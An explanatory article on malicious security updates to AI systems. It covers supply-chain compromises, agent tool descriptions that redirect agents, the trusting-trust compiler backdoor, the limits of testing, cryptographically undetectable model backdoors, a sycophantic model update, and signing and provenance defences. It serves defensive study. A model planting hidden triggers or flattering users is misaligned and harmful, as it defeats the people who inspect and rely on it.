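# Malicious security updates to AI systems: how they work, and how patches are tested and certified

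## How updates reach an AI system

An AI system is mostly software, and like other software it keeps changing after people start to rely on it. Its model is a very large set of learned numbers, called *weights*, that determine how the model behaves. Other programs load the model, feed it text and act on its output. An *update* is a new version of the system's code, model, configuration or tools that replaces an old one. A *security update*, or patch, is an update that a supplier issues to remove a vulnerability, which is a flaw that an attacker could exploit.

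Anyone who takes over the route by which updates arrive can change what the system does. In a *supply-chain attack*, an attacker reaches victims through a supplier, component or channel they trust. The aim is often a *backdoor*, which is hidden behaviour or access that the attacker can use and the owner did not intend. LiteLLM is a package that connects applications to language models. In March 2026, for example, someone uploaded two malicious versions of it to PyPI, the public registry from which most AI software comes. They contained code for stealing passwords and keys and, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), stayed on PyPI for about 40 minutes.

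### The path of one update

Suppose a developer fixes a flaw in a Python package that serves a language model. A colleague should review the new code before it is merged. Everyone who uses the package then trusts the developer to be honest and the reviewer to pay attention. Without a review, one person can do damage alone. A contractor with access to the code of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, pushed a change that redirected funds to the contractor. The case appears in *Supply chain threats*, a catalogue of attacks from the maintainers of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for protecting software against tampering. They think two-person review could have caught it.

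The change then goes into the source repository, the server that holds the project's code and its history, so users must trust whoever runs that server. Attackers broke into the server for the PHP programming language and added two malicious changes to its code.

A *release pipeline*, a chain of automated steps, then builds the software. It fetches the source code and its *dependencies* (the other packages the code needs to run), runs the tests, and packs the result into a single file, the *artifact*. Hardly anyone reads that file, so users must trust the build machine and its administrators as well as the people who read the source code. If the machine is compromised, the artifact can be malicious even when the source code is clean. The attackers of SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, planted a program on its build platform that inserted malicious behaviour during each build.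 SLSA therefore separates *source integrity* (the code is what the producer intended, and nobody altered it after acceptance) from *build integrity* (the package was built from that code, by the producer's own recipe).

Many pipelines also sign the artifact. A *digital signature* is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a key approved exactly this file, so users must trust the holder to keep the key safe. The pipeline itself often holds the key. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that an attacker inside such a pipeline can add malicious code and still produce valid signatures. They add that a single pipeline in an AI project may build the software images, publish the Python packages, export the models and deploy the serving configuration, and that it needs credentials for each job.

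The pipeline then uploads the artifact to a registry using a password or token, and the registry accepts uploads from anyone who has it. LiteLLM's defences failed at this step. The project's initial evidence suggests that the attacker uploaded directly to PyPI, bypassing the official pipeline's review, tests and build.

Last, a person, or more often a script, requests the package from the registry by name. If the request specifies an exact version, which programmers call *pinning*, the machine receives that version. Otherwise it normally receives the newest. The user may not know the package is installed when it was requested only because another package depends on it.

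Every dependency has reached the system by the same path, with its own developers, servers and tokens. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference AI system from 48 open-source projects, each with documented production use, and traced their dependencies. The projects name 4,664 packages directly, and those bring in others, for a total of 11,508. For every line of code in the 48 projects, the dependencies added nearly four more. Few operators probably run all 48 projects at once, but the count omits the further dependencies of components written in C and C++.

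### What gets updated

Besides code, AI systems receive several other kinds of update, and the update path was not designed for all of them.

Cesarano and Monperrus divide artifacts into *symbolic* and *trained*. Source code, prompt templates and the recipes for building software images are symbolic. Someone wrote out their logic, so a reviewer can compare the old and new versions and see what changed. Weights are trained, and comparing two versions of them shows that an enormous number of values have changed, which reveals very little about what the model will now do.

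A model update doesn't have to replace all the weights. An *adapter* is a small file of extra weights that changes the behaviour of a larger model, and it takes much less compute to train and less bandwidth to send. It must be used with the exact model version it was trained for. With any other version the behaviour is undefined, and no package manager checks that the two match. Operators also compress models by storing the weights at lower precision, which reduces the cost of running them. The compressed file tends to keep the original's name even though its answers can differ.

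Configuration covers the prompts that frame each request, the rules of content filters, and the routing that determines which model version handles each request. Someone who edits the routing can move all of a company's traffic to a different model without touching a model file. Similarly, when a provider changes a model that customers use over the internet, their applications use the new one from the next request, without the customers installing anything. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months.

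Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other programs. They load tools, plugins and *skills*, which are packaged instructions for a kind of task. Many tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which each tool comes with a written description that the model reads. A new description can redirect an agent without a change to any program, but the client software does not alert users when a description changes, according to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to such systems. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* that an update to a plugin the user already trusts can add commands that run with the host machine's privileges and without new approval.

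### What it means to patch a model

In ordinary software the flaw sits in particular lines. An engineer rewrites them, and a test that used to fail now passes.

Vendors of conventional software release fixes on "Patch Tuesday", and customers install them under their own patching policy. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), a study by a Microsoft team that interviewed staff at 28 organisations, found no clear guidelines for patching models. It was also unclear how anyone would confirm that a patched model performed as well as the old one and had lost its weaknesses. The paper's example is a drastic remedy: Microsoft suspended its chatbot, Tay, after an attack corrupted it.

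*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) draws on full access to deployed systems with millions of users. Models in these systems were slow to replace because other programs relied on their outputs following a certain distribution. A new model disrupted those programs even when it was better, so engineers had to run the old version beside it until enough fresh data had built up. As a result, exploitable flaws often persisted for long periods. The researchers advised leaving the model alone and guarding it with separate defences, which engineers can change quickly.

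By 2023 there was something like a consensus that AI models are hard to patch. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reported on a workshop of experts from industry, universities and government. According to the paper, patching a model may require expensive retraining, which can make the model worse at its ordinary work, and sometimes no patch is feasible. Musser and colleagues expected developers to reduce the risk from a flaw more often than they remove the flaw, and to leave systems with known vulnerabilities online.

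Patching a model now usually means retraining, fine-tuning or filtering. Retraining produces a new model. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, and may change all the weights or only an adapter. Filtering leaves the model unchanged and screens its inputs and outputs. OpenAI says that it updates its models by fine-tuning a pre-trained base model on a broad set of ideal responses (quoted in Willison, 2025). By May 2025, a year after its launch, the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT had gone through five major updates of this kind.

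Lighter methods exist too. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, leave the weights frozen and ship a short learned prefix, a block of numbers that goes in front of every input. Call the released model $M$, a safer reference model $M'$, and the prefix $P$. The ideal patch is the one that brings the answers of $M$ as close as possible to those of $M'$, on average over a set of prompts $x$:

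$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{M'}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{M}(\cdot \mid [P; x])\big)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is a model's probabilities for the next piece of text, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Vendors often cannot see those probabilities, so Arif and colleagues approximate the goal in two stages. They first train the prefix to imitate the safer model's answers, then train it further on pairs of answers to favour the safer model's answer over the original model's. The patch adds 0.003% to the parameter count of a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. It made the models they tested less toxic, less biased and more likely to refuse harmful requests.

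A reader of the four rewritten lines can see where the fault was, but nobody can read the roughly 200,000 numbers in the prefix. The prefix's makers specified only that the model should answer more like another model on prompts of a certain kind. The model's old weights remain in place. Arif and colleagues found that their toxicity patch also worked on a second set of prompts, which is encouraging, but they had to run the model to find out. A patch this small is also convenient for both vendors and attackers to distribute.

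### Why a security update makes a good carrier

Security engineers have long urged people to install patches quickly. The standard recommendation, as Evtimov and colleagues restate it, is to release a fix as soon as one exists, so that exploitable flaws do not remain in software already in use. The pressure to patch quickly is growing, and the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security agency, has warned that AI may shorten the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation, as reported in Digital Watch's *Australia’s ASD outlines AI opportunities and risks in cyber defence*. Installing patches quickly is sound advice when the patches are genuine, but it also teaches users not to examine them closely. In many organisations, a script fetches the newest version overnight without any user involvement.

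Updates delivered this way often run with extensive access. Release pipelines hold publishing credentials. MCP servers, the programs that give agents their tools, "typically run with high trust and broad permissions", according to the security company Snyk (quoted in The Hacker News, *First Malicious MCP Server Found*, 2025).

People may also trust an update because they already trust its source or an earlier version. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) notes that an attacker who publishes a package under a look-alike name must trick each victim into a new installation, while one who hijacks an existing source of agent skills can send the payload as a routine update to people who already rely on it. Attackers can also build trust themselves. One published an email tool for agents under the name of the email company Postmark. Postmark reports that after 15 versions, the attacker added a backdoor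 that secretly copied emails to an outside server.

The attacker does not need to call the update a security fix for any of this. That label would help most against a careful organisation that delays ordinary updates but lets urgent patches through immediately.

### How an update does harm, and what a check can ask

The most familiar threat is malicious code in the software, which typically steals credentials or gives an attacker access to the machine. Model files can carry such code too. In February 2024, researchers disclosed about a hundred models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, that would run an attacker's code on any machine that loaded them.

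A backdoor in the weights needs no foreign program, so there is none for a malware scanner to detect. The attacker changes the model so that it behaves normally until a particular input or condition, called a *trigger*, makes it do something the owner never intended.

The remaining possibility is an honest mistake, with no attacker involved. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

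Someone checking an update can ask who sent it, how it was made, and what it does. A signature identifies the publisher and shows that the file has not changed since its release. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the New Zealand edition of an international guide, notes that signatures do not reveal changes made before publication. A *provenance attestation*, a signed record of the source and the build process, shows how the file was made, but an attacker who controls the training machines can obtain a valid one for a poisoned model. An outsider can sometimes check code by repeating the build and comparing the results, but this fails for weights because two runs of the same training procedure give different numbers. Someone has to test an update to learn what it does.

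Signatures, build records and behavioural tests catch different problems, so none of them can replace the others. OpenAI's sycophantic update came from the right company through its usual process, so only a test of its behaviour could have stopped it. The malicious LiteLLM packages had not come through the project's pipeline, so a user who required a build record would have had reason to refuse them without testing them. A backdoor planted in the weights at a trusted supplier is harder to catch, because the signature and build record can both be in order and the model will pass ordinary tests unless one of them happens to contain the trigger.

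Governments have so far mostly extended the rules for other software. The international guide, which the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) revised in March with agencies from seven other countries, tells organisations to validate AI components "as they would with any other piece of software" and to verify and test each new model version before approving it. Siva Kumar and colleagues reached much the same conclusion in 2020. The claim at issue, that model updates need the same testing and certification as other code, goes only slightly further. *Certification* here means an assessor's formal statement that a product or process meets a stated standard.

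At a minimum, the claim means that new weights should get at least as much scrutiny before entering a system as a new version of a Python package, and it is hard to see a good argument against that. It could also mean that checks developed for code will establish as much about a model as they do about code. This is far more doubtful, because a reviewer can read, compare and rebuild code but can do very little of this with weights.

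## What testing can and cannot prove about a patch

Reviewing a patch's source code can miss malicious instructions in the program that actually runs. A program called a *compiler* translates source code into an *executable*, the file of machine instructions that the computer runs, and a corrupted compiler can add instructions that appear nowhere in the source. Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, explained in his Turing Award lecture how such a compiler could also hide its own corruption.

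### A compiler that hides its own backdoor

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) begins with the programmers' puzzle of writing a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Such a program can carry any amount of extra code and will copy that too.

Next he showed that a compiler can retain information its source no longer contains. Programmers write the C compiler in C, so each version compiles the next. Suppose they want to add a symbol for the vertical tab character. The old compiler doesn't recognize the symbol, so they first write the character's number, 11, into the compiler's source and compile it. The resulting compiler recognizes the symbol, so they can now replace the number in the source with the symbol. Every later version will still translate the symbol as 11, although the number is now only in the executable.

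Thompson added two pieces of code to a compiler. The first recognised the Unix login program and compiled it so that it also accepted a password he knew. The second recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both pieces again. He compiled this version once, installed it, and deleted both pieces from the source. From then on, anyone who compiled the clean source with the installed compiler got a compiler with the backdoor in it.

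Ken Thompson actually built the backdoored compiler he described, and another group at Bell Labs copied it. The group noticed something was wrong only because a bug made the compiler grow each time it compiled itself. The original code is 99 lines plus a 20-line script and was written by June 1975, according to research!rsc's *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023), a blog post that shows the code running on a simulated machine.

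A programmer who fixed a flaw in that group's login program would have reinstalled the backdoor along with the fix, no matter how carefully colleagues read the new code. Ordinary tests would have missed the backdoor too. As Wheeler (2009) points out in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a login program with a hidden password behaves correctly until someone types that password.

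### Checking one compiler with another

Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you did not totally create yourself. Wheeler's dissertation offers a less drastic answer called *diverse double-compiling*, which uses a second, independently developed compiler to check the first. It builds on an idea Henry Spencer posted in 1998.

In the simplest case the suspect compiler compiles itself. Call its executable $c_A$, its published source $s_A$, and the second compiler $c_T$. The check goes as follows:

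1. Compile $s_A$ with $c_T$. This gives a new compiler.
2. Compile $s_A$ again, this time with the new compiler.
3. Compare the result with $c_A$, bit for bit.

If $c(s, k)$ stands for the result of compiling source $s$ with compiler $k$, the test is whether

$$c\big(s_A,\, c(s_A, c_T)\big) = c_A$$

The compiler from step 1 will not match $c_A$ as a file, because a different compiler produced it. But if the suspect is honest, both carry out the same source code, so they should behave alike and turn the same input into the same output. The result of step 2 should therefore match exactly. A backdoor like Thompson's breaks the match: it lives only in the suspect's executable, which played no part in either compilation. (If an older compiler produced the suspect, the checker compiles that older compiler's source in step 1.)

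To use this method, the checker needs good reason to believe that nothing in the second compiler, the machine or the comparison program would affect this particular result. The second compiler can be slow or limited, and could even contain a backdoor that does not act here, but it must interpret the source code as the source requires. The suspect compiler must also produce the same file whenever it gets the same input, a property that makes reproducible builds possible. Wheeler often found that people could not recreate a compiler even by repeating its original build, because their records left out some of the inputs, so a mismatch can occur without any tampering.

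Wheeler proved that, under these assumptions, a match means the executable corresponds to its source. The source could still be malicious, so someone has to read it, but what they find now applies to the program that runs. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including GCC, a large compiler in industrial use, and a small compiler with a deliberate backdoor, which the method exposed. To escape detection, an attacker would have to corrupt both the suspect compiler and every other compiler used to check it.

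Model weights have no readable source that could play the part of $s_A$, so a tester has to run the model.

### What a clean test run shows

Suppose a model fails on a fraction $p$ of inputs. The probability that it passes $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after $n$ clean tests, at the usual 95% confidence level, set this probability to 5%:

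$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 tests without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the model fails on no more than about one input in a thousand. This bound is 3 divided by the number of tests, where the 3 is $-\ln 0.05$ (2.996) rounded up.

Testing works well for catching accidental faults. If an update spoils 1% of answers, 300 tests have a 95% chance of revealing it. A small test can easily detect a change as widespread as GPT-4o's sycophancy, provided the testers count flattery as a failure.

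But the bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) therefore require testers to define the intended use precisely, draw independent random samples from it, and keep all information about those samples from the developers. They reject fixed test sets for certification because the contents would eventually leak into training. A supplier who runs the same suite on every patch has this problem even without an attacker. An attacker who obtains the suite can confirm in advance that the backdoored model passes.

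An attacker also chooses which input to send. Take a backdoor whose trigger is four specific tokens in a row. Tokens are the words and parts of words that a language model reads, and a vocabulary might contain 50,000 of them. The number of possible four-token sequences is

$$50{,}000^4 = 6.25 \times 10^{18}$$

A million random four-token tests have a probability of about $10^6 / (6.25 \times 10^{18}) = 1.6 \times 10^{-13}$ of including the trigger. Longer prompts help a little, because a thousand random tokens contain 997 sequences of four, but a million such prompts still have less than two chances in ten billion of including it. If all million four-token tests pass, the tester can correctly report a failure rate below three in a million on random four-token inputs, even though an attacker who knows the trigger can make the model fail every time.

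Some triggers, such as a year or a company's name, may well turn up in ordinary test data by accident. An attacker who expects testing therefore has good reason to choose a rarer one.

Repeated rounds of testing and repair can also miss a rare trigger. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) proves that these rounds eventually cover every attack in a finite set if three conditions hold. Each round must have at least a fixed chance $\epsilon$ of finding each remaining attack, repairs must work, and later updates must not undo them. With $N$ attacks, $\ln(N/\delta)/\epsilon$ rounds are enough to cover them all with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. For a single four-token trigger and a million random tries per round, $\epsilon$ is $1.6 \times 10^{-13}$, and 95% confidence takes about 19 trillion rounds. The condition on later updates is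 also hard to meet, because further fine-tuning can disrupt a model's earlier safety training. Testers therefore have to repeat the old tests after every patch.

Random testing therefore can't rule out a secret trigger, but an inspector can use more efficient methods that don't depend on hitting it by luck. They can search the training data for planted examples or look for statistical traces of a backdoor in the model's internal activity. An inspector who has the model's weights can also work towards a suspicious input step by step. Cryptographers have asked whether a clever enough attacker could defeat all of these methods.

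### Backdoors that no query can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering a few insignificant digits, and it sells this service to applicants.

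The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient procedure can tell the company's model from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Under *black-box* undetectability, the inspector can only send inputs and see outputs, like a customer who uses a model over the internet. Under *white-box* undetectability, the inspector also has all the weights. White-box undetectability is harder for an attacker to achieve because an inspector with the weights can run every query-based check and many others, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out.

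The black-box construction uses a digital signature scheme, in which a secret key produces signatures and a public key checks them. The attacker adds a signature checker to any finished classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), and the two run side by side. The checker treats part of each input as a message and another part, such as the least significant digits, as a possible signature. For practically every input, the signature is invalid and the system returns the original model's answer. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides that answer with whatever the attacker wants.

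Finding even one input on which the two models differ would require forging a digital signature. The proof assumes only that there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography makes the same assumption. Seeing some of the attacker's altered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.

Fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that an attacker can rebuild any neural network, with one extra layer, so that the standard training method leaves every weight unchanged. Anyone who tried to fine-tune such a network and saw nothing change would be suspicious, but a customer who only runs the model would not notice.

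The construction is not designed to hide the signature checker from someone who reads the weights, so an inspector might recognise it and reject the model without learning the key. But the inspector could not produce a working trigger, so a policy of accepting every model until someone demonstrates a failure would let this one through.

### Backdoors hidden in the weights

For white-box undetectability, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues turned to a much simpler kind of model, called *random Fourier features*. It has one hidden layer and makes a yes-or-no decision from the sign of a sum:

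$$h(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right)$$

The trainer draws the vectors $g_i$ and the shifts $b_i$ at random and keeps them fixed, so training sets only the weights $w_i$. An honest trainer draws each $g_i$ from a normal distribution, while a dishonest one uses a distribution that looks normal but has a faint periodic pattern along one secret direction. Adding a fixed secret vector to any input then flips the sign of every cosine, and therefore of their sum, which reverses the decision.

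An inspector could detect the pattern efficiently only by solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that are assumed to be hard. The paper gives a similar construction for another type of network with one hidden layer. This construction relies on the hardness of *sparse PCA*, the problem of finding a faint signal that involves only a few of many variables.

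In these constructions, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers. The data is the customer's own and the training program runs as specified, so a truthful record of both would not expose the backdoor. Repeating the training with the same random numbers would reproduce the backdoor. As in Wheeler's method, a match confirms where the model came from but does not show that the inputs were harmless. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers, or that several servers generate them jointly so that one honest server is enough. The company would also have to prove that it ran the training correctly, which takes considerably more computing than the training itself. These measures help a customer who rents computing power, but they help much less if the customer relies on the company to decide how to train the model.

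Anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker alters it can recover the random-feature backdoor's key by subtracting one from the other. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that the key gives an attacker little advantage, because someone without it can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even more effectively.

Bogdanov and colleagues constructed a backdoor that gives its owner an advantage in networks with many layers. The first layer multiplies the input by an $m \times n$ matrix $A$ of random numbers, with $m$ much smaller than $n$. The attacker picks a secret vector $z$ of plus and minus ones, then draws $A$ so that $Az$ is almost zero. The network then gives nearly the same output for two different inputs, $x$ and $x+z$. In a system that compares images, such a pair could produce a false match. Finding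 a comparable pair without $z$ is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. The backdoor is also *statistically* undetectable, meaning that even an inspector with unlimited computing power has an advantage over guessing of at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

### How far this reaches language models

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. That is a fair summary for inspectors who can only query the model. Their construction based on digital signatures applies to any classifier, and its principle does not depend on the model being small, so it is hard to see how a customer who can only query a language model could rule out a backdoor of this type.

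The conclusion is much too broad when the tester has the weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains why the 2022 proof does not carry over to ordinary pre-trained models. The proof requires a single layer of weights drawn from a known random distribution, so that "no backdoor" has an exact statistical meaning. Trained weights follow no known distribution, and in a network with many layers a hidden signal must also survive from one layer to the next. The newer theorem by Bogdanov and colleagues allows many layers, but the later ones must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the first must remain random and untrained, whereas language models normally learn their first layer along with the others.

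Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, cover far more models, but they assume that the supplier puts every model, honest or not, through *indistinguishability obfuscation*. This cryptographic procedure scrambles a program so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. The backdoor is then undetectable even to someone who has the weights. Text has no last digits for an attacker to adjust, so for language models they also need a way to hide a message in normal-looking text. They call their constructions purely theoretical, and this kind of obfuscation remains impractical. A buyer could also refuse obfuscated models.

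The backdoor construction closest to present systems builds cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports that no efficient search can find the trigger, even with access to the weights, but that the construction falls short of full white-box undetectability. An inspector may therefore be able to detect the backdoor without being able to activate it.

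None of these theorems shows that someone could hide a backdoor in an ordinary language model from every efficient inspection of its weights, and none covers how well cruder backdoors hide. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues think that backdoors planted through poisoned training data would probably fail their definition, because existing statistical methods can detect the traces. But nobody has a method that provably finds every backdoor in an ordinary language model, so a clean inspection doesn't prove that the model is safe, only that the methods the inspector tried found nothing.

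### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. One approach adds random noise to several copies of each input and averages the model's answers. If the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor, the change no longer affects the result. But more noise makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows how much noise is used can design a backdoor that needs a bigger change. The attacker can also corrupt the model's answers for all inputs near a chosen one, which makes the average wrong too.

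Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoid this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) by never querying the model near the suspicious input. They compare their approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from methods for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo $n$ (like hours on a clock) and gets a random 15% of cases wrong. To find $x + y$, a user can pick a random number $u$, have the program compute $x + u$ and $y - u$, and then have it add the two results, so that $u$ cancels out. Each of the three requests involves a random number, so it doesn't matter whether the program is wrong about $x + y$ in particular. One attempt fails at most about 45% of the time, and the majority answer over many attempts is almost certainly right.

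A similar method works for a model that predicts a quantity when the true relationship is close to linear. To predict the value at an input $x^*$, the defender picks two random points on a straight line with $x^*$, queries the model at both, fits a line to the two outputs, and takes that line's value at $x^*$. The defender repeats this several times and uses the median. Each point on its own is a typical random input, where an accurate model is usually right, so the attacker can add only a small error to the answer at $x^*$. The number of queries does not depend on how many variables the input has.

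Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues make no security assumption about the model or its supplier. They require only that the model be accurate on average, which the defender can check with random samples. The defender must also know something about the correct answers, for example that they roughly follow a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. The researchers show that no method of this kind can work without some such assumption. The assumption might be realistic for a credit score, but nobody knows of a comparable rule for the right reply to a request in English, so the guarantee does not currently extend to language models.

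## Signatures, build records and reproducible builds

Tests of behaviour can miss a rare trigger, so a careful user also wants evidence of where an update came from and how it was made. Signatures, build records and reproducible builds provide this evidence. Each stops particular attacks, but only if the attacker doesn't control what it relies on, such as a key, a build machine or the source code.

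### Hashes and signatures

A *hash function* turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and for a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to find two files with the same hash. A user who recorded a file's hash last month can tell whether today's download is the same file. This reveals whether someone has swapped the file on a server or in transit, provided the recorded hash is genuine. A hash copied from the same web page as the file gives little protection, because an attacker who can replace one can usually replace the other. Users also can't use the hash of an old version to decide whether to accept a new one.

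Recording only a version number is weaker. A release on PyPI is a set of files for different operating systems and versions of Python, and until July 2026 a project could add files to a release years after publishing it. Someone with a stolen token could have added a malicious file to an old, stable release, and users who had pinned that exact version might have received it. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old (*Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026).

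PyPI knew of no attack using the method. Its staff first discussed a rule in January 2024, but some projects relied on late additions to support new versions of Python, and the discussion stalled. It resumed after the LiteLLM compromise of March 2026. The staff found that only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had added a file for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release. The rule does not stop an attacker from publishing a new version or adding a file to a recent one. PyPI also tells users not to rely on the rule yet, because users' software cannot confirm that a release is closed.

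A user who has a project's public key can use digital signatures to check every later release. Nobody without the private key, including the people who run the registry, can produce a valid signature. This works only if the private key stays secret and the user knows which public key belongs to the project. Even then, a valid signature shows only who approved the file, not that the file is harmless.

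### Old files with valid signatures

A file's signature remains valid even after someone finds a flaw in the file. Suppose version 1.5 of a package fixes a flaw in version 1.4. An attacker who controls a download server can keep offering version 1.4 with its genuine signature, so users never receive the patch. TUF's *Security* page calls this a *freeze attack*. In a *rollback attack*, the server offers a version older than the one the user already has. In a *mix-and-match attack*, it combines files that were never current at the same time, such as a new program and an outdated dependency.

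TUF, The Update Framework, is a design for update systems that counters these attacks with additional signed files. TUF's *Roles and metadata* describes four, each with its own keys:

- The *root* file lists the keys for all four roles and how many of them must sign.
- The *targets* file lists the hash and size of every file that users can download.
- The *snapshot* file lists the current version of the targets file and of any further lists that the project has delegated to others, so an attacker cannot combine lists from different dates.
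- The *timestamp* file gives the hash of the current snapshot. It expires quickly, and a machine signs a new one at regular intervals.

A program checking for updates fetches the timestamp file first, then follows the hashes to the snapshot, the targets file and the update. It rejects anything older than what it has already received, which prevents a rollback. An attacker who blocks the connection still cannot produce a fresh timestamp, so once the old one expires, the program can detect that it may be missing updates.

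The timestamp key has to be on an online machine, where theft is most likely. Someone who steals only that key can hide new updates for a while. Approving a malicious update takes the targets keys, which the project can keep offline and divide among several people. Suppose three people each hold a key, any two signatures are enough, and each key independently has a 5% chance of being stolen. The probability that a thief gets at least two is

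$$3(0.05)^2(0.95) + (0.05)^3 \approx 0.7\%$$

This benefit largely disappears if all three keys are on the same build server, because an attacker who breaks into that server gets all of them. The user's program must also have started with a genuine root file.

### Recording how a file came to exist

TUF delivers the file that the key holders approved, but they may have approved a tampered file if someone had already tampered with the build machine. A provenance attestation covers the build step, typically using *in-toto*, a standard format for signed statements about how software was made. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), a record under SLSA includes the build platform's identity, the instructions and settings it used, and the hashes of the dependencies. The attestation also includes the hash of the finished file, so an attacker cannot attach it to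 a different file.

A build record is useful only if someone compares it with what they expected, for example that a particular platform built the file from the project's own repository. SLSA cites the attack on Codecov, a maker of code-testing tools. The attacker used leaked credentials to put a malicious file in the storage where customers downloaded the company's software. A build record would have shown that the file did not come from the expected repository and build.

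SLSA's *Build* track has three levels. At level 1 a build record exists, but an attacker can easily forge it. At level 2 a hosted build platform generates and signs the record, which guards against tampering after the build. At level 3 the platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key away from the build steps that the project's developers write, so a malicious step cannot forge the record.

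All of this assumes that the build platform is trustworthy. A package's SLSA level also doesn't cover its dependencies, so a level 3 package may contain another with no build record. According to SLSA's threat list, the framework cannot directly stop a producer from deliberately publishing malicious source code.

### Keys that last for minutes

A project that signs its releases with one key must protect that key for years. Sigstore, a public signing service, replaces it with a new key for each signature. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains the process:

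1. The release pipeline proves its identity with a token from the service that runs it.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that links a new key to this identity and soon expires.
3. The pipeline signs the file.
4. The signature and certificate go into a public log to which anyone can add but from which nobody can delete.

Users can still check the signature after the certificate expires, because the log holds proof of the signing. No old key remains for a thief to steal. An attacker who uses the project's identity leaves an entry in the log. The log does not block anything by itself, but the project can discover the entry if someone monitors the log.

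Users must also specify whose signature they expect, since anyone can obtain a valid signature under their own name. A certificate identifies the signer by the repository, the workflow file and the branch or tag (a label for a particular version of the code). Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, compared these identities between successive releases. Among packages with at least two signatures of this kind, 75.8% were flagged for a change at some point, largely because each new version can bring a new tag. Ignoring the branch and tag reduced the share to 13.9%.

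PyPI uses a similar method for uploads, called *Trusted Publishing*. A maintainer registers the project's pipeline once. At each release the pipeline proves its identity, and PyPI returns an upload token. According to PyPI's *Security model and considerations*, malware is less likely to find this token because the pipeline does not need to store it, and has little time to use it because it expires after 15 minutes. Projects that switch must also cancel their old tokens. In 2024 an attacker used one that was still valid to publish two malicious versions of Ultralytics, a computer-vision package. In the same document, PyPI warns projects to keep limiting who can start the pipeline, because anyone who can start it can publish.

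deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* distinguishes two kinds of attestation that PyPI accepts. A *publish attestation* shows which registered pipeline uploaded the file, while SLSA provenance links the file to its source code and build. ONNX, a library for exchanging models between AI frameworks, publishes attestations with its releases. A user can run one command to confirm that a file came from the project's own pipeline and has not changed since.

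By the end of 2025, more than 50,000 projects used Trusted Publishing, according to PyPI (2025). Trusted Publishing accounted for over 20% of that year's file uploads, and 17% of uploads carried an attestation. But Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, surveyed PyPI and three other registries and found attestations on the latest release of only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry. Active projects are probably more likely to use attestations, and they also upload more files.

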